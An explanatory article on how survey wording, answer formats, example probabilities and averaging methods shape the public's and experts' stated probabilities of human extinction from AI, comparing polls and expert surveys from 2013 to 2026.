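# How the public states the probability of human extinction from AI, and how expert figures change the answer

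## Stated probabilities, beliefs and expert figures

Surveys sometimes ask the public how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction, and people usually answer with a percentage. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 people in the United States, 500 of them in its main round, how likely it was that humanity, if it developed very advanced AI, would "go extinct or be substantially disempowered" as a result. The median answer was 11%, according to the group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

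A reader objected in the comments that the world would look very different if the public truly believed the chance of extinction was 1 in 9. People who saw that much danger would presumably vote, save and protest in ways that most people do not. The question's wording explains part of this gap between stated belief and behaviour. The question is conditional on very advanced AI, has no end date and counts disempowerment as well as death. Someone who answers 11% but thinks such AI has only a 50% chance of ever arriving puts the overall risk from it at 5.5%. That is still about 1 in 18, so the wording only partly answers the objection.

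Discussing this requires distinguishing what people believe from what they answer. A person's *credence* is how likely they think something is, as a number from 0 to 1, whether or not they ever state it. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is more likely than heads on a fair coin has a credence above 0.5 in rain, even if they have never thought of a number. A *stated probability* is the number a person gives when a survey asks how likely something is. *Elicitation* is the procedure used to get that number, and it consists of the question, the required answer format, any examples, and any payment for answering well. The 11% is a stated probability, but the reader's complaint is about the credence behind it, which nobody observed.

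### Percentages, "1 in X" and odds

A probability *p*, given as a number from 0 to 1, can also be written as 100 × *p* percent, as "1 in X" where X is 1/*p*, or as odds of (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1 against the event.

| Percentage | From 0 to 1 | 1 in X | Odds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 11% | 0.11 | about 1 in 9 | about 8 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.38% | 0.0038 | about 1 in 263 | about 262 to 1 |
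| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 1 in 1 million | 999,999 to 1 |

Strictly, odds compare the chances against an event with the chances for it, so a 1 in 9 chance means odds of 8 to 1 against. Many people say "odds" when they mean the 1-in-X form, and for rare events the difference hardly matters.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10% is one order of magnitude above 1% and two above 0.1%. This measure suits small probabilities because percentage points hide the differences between them. For example, 1% is ten thousand times 0.0001%, but the two are less than one percentage point apart. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that members of the public gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower in a 1-in-X form than in percentages, a difference as large as the gap between 10% and 1 in 10 million.

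### Median and mean

Suppose five people state probabilities of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 23.2%. If the highest answer were 40% instead of 90%, the mean would drop to 13.2% and the median would stay at 5%. Answers about extinction tend to be lopsided like this, because nobody can answer below zero while a few people answer very high, and those few high answers raise the mean without changing the median.

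Low answers affect the mean much less. If the person who said 1% had said 1 in a million instead, an answer four orders of magnitude lower, the mean would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. The mean therefore depends mainly on how high the alarmed people's answers are, and hardly at all on whether the others think the danger is small or negligible.

In AI Impacts' public poll, the median answer was 11% and the mean was 24%. The mean was also well above the median among experts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered an extinction question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0 to 70%. Press reports sometimes confuse the two averages. IFLScience, for example, called the survey's 5% median the "mean prediction".

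### What goes into a stated number

A simple model helps to sort the explanations for an answer such as 11%:

stated probability = credence (if there is one) + effects of the question + effects of the answer format + effects of the respondent + effects of any number just seen

The plus signs are shorthand, since a change of format can multiply an answer rather than add a few points to it. "Credence" has a bracket after it because some people may have no settled view before a pollster asks, and may come up with a number on the spot.

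The probability a person states can depend on the outcome, time limit and conditions in the question. It can also depend on the answer format, such as a text box, a slider, a set of buttons with ranges or a blank after "1 in". Some respondents round to the nearest 5 or 10, some write 50 when they mean that they do not know, and some may want to sound concerned or level-headed. A number they have just seen, such as an example in the instructions or a figure credited to experts, can also affect their answers.

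The reader who objected to the 11% had a small version of this model in mind. They suspected that some bias leads people to state a higher probability than they believe, and that an expert figure such as 5% then pulls their answer down towards it. If so, a person could lower their number after hearing that experts see a substantial risk, without changing how much danger they believe there is.

Researchers cannot tell from a single answer how much the person's credence and the question format each contributed, but they can test the effect of format by randomly assigning people to two formats and asking both groups the same question. The groups' credences should match on average, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the format. This comparison does not show which format comes closer to what people believe, or whether they had a definite belief at all.

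### The expert figures in circulation

Several of the numbers the public hears come from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The October 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Some were asked the general question on extinction, which sought the probability, with no time limit, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was the 5% given above.

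AI Impacts collected the answers for the next edition in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. The median on the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less.

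The doubling of the median probably overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only about two points. The quartiles and the median all fall on round numbers (1, 10 and 25%), which suggests that answers cluster at such numbers, a pattern called heaping. When many people answer 5% and many answer 10%, a modest shift in opinion or a slightly different sample can move the median from 5% to 10%.

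The sample also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. Portfolio reports the survey team's caution that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

Lower figures come from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and superforecasters, who are people selected for their excellent record on short-range forecasting questions. The median probability given for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. For extinction from AI by the same date, the medians were about 3% among the domain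 experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of argument, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They also acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events. Accurate forecasts over two years are some reason to take a person's forecast for 2100 seriously, but nobody has a track record on forecasts that far ahead.

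Expert figures are also stated probabilities, so the model above applies to them. After the tournament report came out, a commenter asked whether the specialists' estimates might also be much lower in a 1-in-X format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect than among the public because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that an effect smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be enormous.

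Individual researchers supply the most widely circulated figures. People in the industry use "p(doom)" to mean the probability that AI will cause human extinction (Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His post was part of a burst of warnings that caught the attention of many non-experts, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

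The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Others gave higher figures in interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research released. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he himself finds absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. SMARTmania, the Czech site that reported this in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, notes that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented among them. The range runs from effectively zero for Yann LeCun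 to 99% for Roman Yampolskiy, according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

These figures cover different outcomes and time periods. AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time. The tournament figures are for extinction by 2100, and Hubinger's figure is for the next ten years. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Irving specified no period, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The term "P(doom)" is also used for different outcomes. Field uses it for an existential catastrophe, while AI Impacts used it to label a poll question that includes disempowerment.

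The time limit alone can change a comparison. If we assume, only to put two figures on one scale, that the danger is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years comes to about 1% a year, and the tournament experts' 3% over the 78 years to 2100 comes to about 0.04% a year. These yearly figures differ by a factor of more than 25, up from about three for the original figures.

The same percentage can also refer to a milder outcome than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over several rounds and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes in 2025–2030 if business went on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, either of which would be terrible but very far from extinction.

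Qualifications to expert figures get lost when the figures are reported to the public. Hubinger's "next decade" became "this decade" in the summary at the top of the L.A. Times article and "by 2030" in Shendruk's essay criticizing the number. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave the tournament's estimate for human extinction from AI as near 3%. This was the experts' median, and the superforecasters' median, which was left out, was about an eighth of that.

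Shendruk mainly objects that p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that there are no past extinctions by AI from which to compute a rate. An expert's number may still convey how seriously an informed person takes a danger, as a doctor's "one in ten" can for a disease without precedent, but it is no more precise than the judgement behind it. It also doesn't show how the danger ranks among the expert's concerns. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A researcher can think extinction 10% likely and still think mostly about other things most days. That is some reason to be cautious about inferring from the public's calm that its 11% estimate was meaningless.

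Chatbots may now pass on expert figures too. Kauk asked 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, the question put to researchers in 2023. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a narrower spread than among the experts. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by the models' training. A person who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on "experts say 10%" may well get the experts' number back.

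## What numbers people give in surveys

In 2013, years before AI became a common worry, Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia about human extinction. Of these, 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. The lowest available answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so people who thought the risk was far smaller could not say so.

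In an online study in July 2018, 395 people in the US typed a percentage from 0 to 100 for the "percent chance that humans will be wiped out in the next 50 years", and did the same for 100 and 500 years. Some saw "go extinct" instead of "be wiped out", which made no significant difference. The median answers were 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. The means were 8%, 16% and 29%.

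These medians imply, oddly, that the risk rises and then falls. A 1% chance over the first 50 years and a 5% chance over the first 100 imply a risk of about 4% in the second 50 years. The 20% chance over 500 years then implies only about 2% for each later 50-year period. A few people may really expect the danger to peak around the end of this century, but it seems more likely that respondents, who saw all three questions, picked a low, a middling and a higher number for three periods of increasing length.

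Spencer Greenberg had run several similar studies in 2017, and his medians for extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. The lowest and highest medians came from identically worded questions, each put to more than 200 people. Greenberg offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%, so a modest difference between two samples could change the median greatly.

### Likelihood questions about AI

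In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 17% of Americans thought it "very likely" that AI would cause human extinction, and another 27% "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, noted that YouGov had set no time limit, so some respondents may have had the very distant future in mind. It asked 2,444 US adults a similar question with two time limits. 9% considered extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

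In June the think tank instead asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (Jamie E and Moss, 2023, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*). The median answer was 15% and the mean 26%. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people put the chance at exactly zero. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys, and the think tank used a statistical model to adjust the results to the make-up of the US adult population.

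The June figures seem to show much more alarm than the April ones, but the different time limits explain part of the difference. If the risk were the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 would mean about a 2% chance within 10 years and a 10% chance within 50. Someone could call a 2% chance "not at all likely" in April and write 15% in June without having changed their mind.

The June questionnaire also included a statement, signed by many prominent AI figures, that ranks the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. If respondents read it before giving a percentage, it may have raised some of their answers. Jamie E and Moss expected the answers to depend heavily on the question and the response options, and they doubted that respondents fully understood what their percentages implied.

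### Polls from 2025 and 2026

YouGov asked 1,770 US adults about AI for Yahoo News in October 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central reports that 61% in the same poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% must have said it was likely both that AI would become too advanced to control and that it would never surpass human intelligence. These outcomes don't strictly contradict each other, but the overlap suggests that some people use "somewhat likely" for anything that sounds plausible.

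A poll for the magazine The Argument got a much lower figure about seven months later. It surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This doesn't necessarily mean that fear of AI halved in the meantime, since registered voters are a different group from all adults and "destroy humanity" can cover more than extinction.

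The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, after that month's warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% believed AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. The remaining 15% or so gave none of these answers.

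The headline figure from this question depends on which answers are counted. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds see at least a moderate risk. The share would be 78% if it included everyone who sees any risk, and 37% if it included only those who see at least a significant risk.

| Survey | Sample | Outcome and time limit | Form of answer | Result |
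|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randle and Eckersley, 2013 | 2,073 adults, four countries | Extinction from any cause, 100 years | List of chances | 24% gave 50% or more |
| Online study, July 2018 | 395 people, US | Extinction from any cause, 50, 100 and 500 years | Percentage | Medians 1%, 5% and 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults, US | Extinction from AI, 10 and 50 years | Words | 9% and 22% "moderately likely" or more |
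| Jamie E and Moss, June 2023 | 2,407 adults, US | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Percentage | Median 15%, mean 26% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | About 570 people, US | Extinction or disempowerment if very advanced AI is developed, no date | Percentage | Median 11%, mean 24% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 adults, US | AI destroys humanity, no date | Words | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters, US | Extinction because of AI, no date | Words | 27% likely |
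| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults, US | AI destroys humanity | Risk levels | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |

The percentages for AI in this table all date from 2023 and 2024, so the 11% and 15% medians cannot show how the public reacted to the events of summer 2026. The polls from 2025 and 2026 cannot be used to update those medians because they use words instead of percentages.

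### Time limits, conditions and outcomes

Extinction within 50 years is at least as likely as extinction within 10, because the longer period includes the shorter one. People's answers rise with the period, but slowly. In 2023 YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within the next decade and 51% within the next millennium. The share was less than three times larger for a period a hundred times longer. For comparison, a steady 2% risk per decade would add up to about 87% over a millennium.

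When a survey question gives no date, respondents have to choose a period themselves. Two people may give the same answer of 50%, even though one means "within my children's lifetime" and the other means "at any point in the future", and the results won't show the difference.

When a question includes a condition such as "if very advanced AI is developed", respondents have to assume something they may doubt. The condition's effect depends on how much they doubt it, which differs between polls. Sentience Institute, which runs the AIMS survey on attitudes to AI, reports that the median respondent in 2023 expected artificial superintelligence within five years. The condition should have little effect on people who expect it that soon, but it could greatly change the answers of the many respondents in the Yahoo News poll who thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence.

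Some survey questions are about AI developed without safeguards or restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans consider serious harm to humanity very likely if companies develop advanced AI "without proper safeguards". In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people attending a talk at Harvard for their views on the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded AI development". Someone who expects governments to step in could give a high answer to both questions and still think that AI will probably not cause extinction. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its answers are a poor guide to public opinion.

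Experts' estimates can depend heavily on what they are asked to assume. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked a panel of experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A survey that told respondents to assume such AI would therefore get an answer close to 10%.

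Answers also depend on which outcome the question names. "Extinct or substantially disempowered" is at least as likely as "extinct", because it also covers futures in which people survive but lose control. A combined answer of 11% could mean 10% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction, or the reverse. Researchers' answers to a similar question are ambiguous in the same way, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how that question was framed.

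The public is sometimes less pessimistic than experts. The institute's 2026 survey also included members of the public, who put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35%. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public may distinguish less between moderate and extreme harm than experts do. Its 35% for this event is only a little over twice the 15% that Americans gave for extinction by 2100 in the June 2023 poll, while the experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. This comparison is rough because the public figures come from different samples and years.

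### Why concern is not a probability

Several well-known polls ask how concerned people are about extinction instead of how likely they think it is. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults in November 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned. A year later the combined share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

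Polls after the summer of 2026 found widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73% cannot be compared with YouGov's earlier 36%, because a potential threat to survival is much less than the end of the human race. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which could mean harm on any scale.

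The 73% figure measures concern, so it doesn't necessarily mean that most people think extinction has a high probability. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a question about concern can mean at least three things: how probable people think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 5 may not be very concerned, perhaps because they expect it to happen long after their death.

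People also worry less in daily life than one might expect from the probabilities they state. In the June 2023 poll with the 26% mean, 68% of adults worried at most a little about the negative effects of AI. Low concern can also have several explanations. In October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 people in the US about 16 possible problems with AI (*Study Report*), and they were least concerned about AI systems suffering. He suggests that respondents may have found this improbable or thought it would not matter morally if it happened.

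The study also found that people concerned about one problem tended to be concerned about the others. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The 16 problems included superintelligence but not extinction. Even so, an answer about extinction may well also reflect how someone feels about AI in general.

Naming a specific danger seems to make people more concerned than naming a broad category that includes it, even though the category must be at least as likely to cause extinction. In YouGov's 2023 poll, about 70% of both frequent AI users and people who never used AI were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. In another YouGov survey, only 41% were concerned about "a technology" doing so, which would include nuclear weapons. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, and many people probably don't think of bombs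 when they read "technology".

Questions about agreement have a further problem: some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead, for a total of 108%. The same tendency could have inflated the survey's figure of 48% who agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction".

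Converting the Politico poll's verbal answers into percentages gives very different results depending on what the words are taken to mean. If "almost certainly" means 90%, "significant" 10%, "moderate" 1% and "very small" practically zero, the mean among those who chose one of these answers is about 21% and the median is 1%. If the words mean 99%, 60%, 30% and 5%, the mean is about 44% and the median is 30%. Both readings are possible, and different respondents may have used different ones.

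A ranking of dangers does not give a probability either. YouGov has asked people in several Western countries to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 9–16% included robots or AI, compared with 53–65% for nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction will leave it out if they consider three other dangers more likely, while someone who thinks every danger on the list is very unlikely to cause extinction may still choose AI.

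News reports sometimes mix up different kinds of survey question. 72news.ru reports that 47.7% of Americans see risks in the uncontrolled development of AI. According to The Blaze, 48% of people in the same poll wanted to pause AI development. The two figures are so close that 72news.ru has probably presented support for a pause as a belief about danger.

### How the answers are distributed

When people give percentages, many answer zero or close to it. In the 2018 study, 34% put the chance of extinction within 50 years at exactly zero and 19% said 1%, while only 5% gave a number in between. Some who said zero were probably rounding down a very small chance. For extinction within 100 years, 20% said zero and 12% said 1%.

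A smaller group gives very high answers. For the 100-year question, 13% of respondents said 50% or more, and their answers alone contributed at least 6.5 points of the 16% mean. In the June 2023 poll on AI, half of the answers were at or below 15% and the mean was 26%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. Jamie E and Moss therefore warn that the mean may be a misleading measure of public opinion and recommend showing the whole distribution.

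The mean can also be far above the median on other questions about AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that the public's median probability that current AI systems have subjective experience was 5%, while the mean was 16%. For 2034, the median was 30% and the mean was 36%. For 2100, the median was 60% and the mean was 58%. The gap shrank and then reversed as the median moved away from zero, so a large gap can occur without any special feelings about extinction.

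## How the answer format changes the number

To compare the public with the participants in its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates on Prolific and asked them about the same dangers. When they answered in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Answers in the 1-in-X form differed from the percentages by about six orders of magnitude.

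Both figures fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the specialists' (6% and 3%). In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Rodriguez and Harris report that Karger, the research director, at first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from asking the experts.

The institute then asked the same group again, but first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1-in-X", and their answers were far lower than before.

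| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | The same as 1 in X | Median with examples and 1 in X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A 2% chance of extinction from AI is 6,000 times the chance that a given person will die from lightning, while a 1 in 30 million chance is one hundredth of that lightning risk.

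If each of these people had held one stable probability and reported it both times, the two medians would have been about the same. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 30 million would round it to 0%, not 2%. Many people must therefore have misreported their probability at least once, changed their minds because of the examples, or had no definite probability in mind to begin with.

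The answers were more consistent about the relative size of the risks. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have a fairly steady sense of AI's share of the total risk but not of the total itself. Or they may have answered the question about all causes and then simply written a slightly lower number for AI.

The lower figures are not obviously more reasonable, even if they may seem more sincere because they fit better with how calmly most people live. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so at a constant rate it has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78 years. Humans are much more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk should be lower. But 1 in 15 million is over a thousand times lower, and it includes the risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as natural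 causes.

### Separating the format from the examples

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from its results which change lowered the answers. Commenters on its announcement disagreed. One thought the format mattered most, because people hear lottery odds as 1 in X and election odds as percentages. Another suspected the list of very unlikely examples and offered a small bet on it.

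An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could settle the question. The institute has results for two of the four combinations:

| | No examples | Ten examples, some very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% for extinction from AI | Unknown |
| 1 in X | Unknown | 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI |

Comparing the two groups given no examples would show the effect of the format, and comparing the two groups that answer in percentages would show the effect of the examples. Both comparisons should use ratios, not percentage points.

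Suppose that the examples alone lowered the median from 2% to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, and that the 1-in-X format alone did the same. Each change would then have divided the median by 100. If the two effects multiplied, people who got both changes would give a median of 1 in 500,000. The actual median of 1 in 30 million is 60 times lower, so the format and the examples would have reinforced each other. This could happen if people find it easier to copy a number from the list when their own answer has the same form.

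A commenter proposed a simpler test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning (0.0003%). Another would answer in the 1-in-X form after seeing more common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples matter more than the format, the percentage group should give lower estimates, and if the format matters more, the 1-in-X group should.

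Nobody seems to have published either experiment for extinction risk. The institute did run another follow-up that removed the least likely examples from the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents then gave the lowest remaining number. The examples therefore affect at least some people's answers, but the follow-up doesn't show how much of the original drop they caused.

Karger suggests that people who pick the lowest number on offer may be badly calibrated, or may just mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, they are using the list as a ranking and mean "at least as unlikely as anything here". The medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million fit the second explanation quite well, since both are only slightly lower than the 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president.

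A third, less-discussed difference between the surveys is that the respondents had already answered once when the institute showed them a list of tiny probabilities. Some may have concluded that the researchers found their first answers too high. People who agreed to take part again may also have differed from those who didn't. Assigning new respondents to the four groups at random would avoid both problems.

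### Why the format matters

When people answer in percentages, they find whole numbers easiest to give, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to type 0.0001 and get the number of zeros right. Most people don't bother with such numbers, which would explain why so few respondents in the 2018 study answered between 0 and 1%.

This explanation is incomplete, because people can still enter tiny numbers in a percentage box. In the institute's first survey, the public's median for extinction from AI was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Half of the respondents therefore gave 0.001% or less for 2030, yet the median for 2050 was a thousand times higher. It is hard to think of a view about AI that would justify such a jump. A simpler explanation is that people considered extinction by 2030 practically impossible and extinction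 by 2050 unlikely but possible, and that 1% is the number that comes to mind for "unlikely but possible".

For some people that number may be even higher. Karger recalled a podcast interview in which a New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist. Asked if that meant zero, she replied, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Karger thinks this shows that very smart people can be miscalibrated about unlikely events. She may also have meant 15% literally and been comparing herself with people who give 50%. Either way, she gave 15% as an optimistic answer, though it sounds alarming as the median of a public poll.

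Asking about a rare event may also raise the answer. According to Morris, who wrote about the institute's research plans with its staff, people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a similar contrast between people's probability estimates, which are too sensitive to rare events, and their repeated choices, which give such events too little weight. This could explain why a survey gets higher numbers than people's everyday attitudes suggest. It cannot explain the difference between the institute's two surveys, because both asked about extinction.

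Respondents can also take the available answers as a hint about which answers are normal. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, for example, the lowest option of 1 in 100 may have looked like a normal answer for something practically impossible. AI Impacts got lower answers when people chose from buttons with ranges. A list of examples can work the same way, and may also pull answers towards particular numbers, which psychologists call anchoring.

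The 1-in-X form is also easy to get wrong. People may reverse the scale, since a larger X means a smaller risk, and leaving out three zeros makes the stated risk a thousand times larger. Most people also have little experience with such numbers. Karger suspects that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

The phrase "1 in 15 million" also leaves unclear what the 15 million are. For lightning, they are people, and respondents can imagine a large city in which a few die that way. There is only one humanity, so for extinction they have to imagine millions of possible futures instead. Even doctors can find this kind of exercise hard. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who had to estimate probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus, which is uncommon in the Netherlands. They found it very difficult, and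 sometimes impossible, to picture a hundred patients with certain characteristics.

Research on weather forecasts gives no clear reason to prefer either frequencies, such as "1 in 10", or probabilities. Some earlier studies favoured frequencies, but Joslyn and Nichols found in 2009 that people understood a forecast better as a probability, according to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014). In experiments that Joslyn and colleagues reported in 2008, the choice between the two mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make. These studies tested how well people understand a number they are given, not how they come up with one, and they dealt with events much more common than extinction.

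### Scales for very small probabilities

Respondents can mark a point on a line instead of typing a number, but an ordinary line from 0 to 1 is useless for very small probabilities. On a 10-centimetre line, 1% is one millimetre from the zero end, and 1 in a million is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from it, far less than the width of a pen stroke.

Such a line can also distort larger probabilities. The medical experts in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* marked several estimates on one line labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with having so few reference points, and they seem to have spaced their marks partly so that the marks looked neat. A survey that puts the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics on a single line could have the same problem.

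Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues designed a scale for medical risks that lets respondents express a tiny probability without counting zeros. A magnifying glass drawn at the lower end enlarges the range from 0 to 1% and divides it logarithmically, so each factor of ten takes up the same length. For example, the distance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is the same as the distance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

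The lowest probability shown on a logarithmic scale can affect the answers people give. On a scale from 1 in a million up to certainty, the midpoint is 1 in 1,000. If the scale starts at 1 in a billion, the midpoint is about 1 in 32,000. A respondent who has no idea and marks the middle would give an answer about 32 times lower on the second scale. On an ordinary percentage scale, the same person might answer 50%. A logarithmic scale lets people give very small answers, but researchers can't tell from the scale alone whether people mean them.

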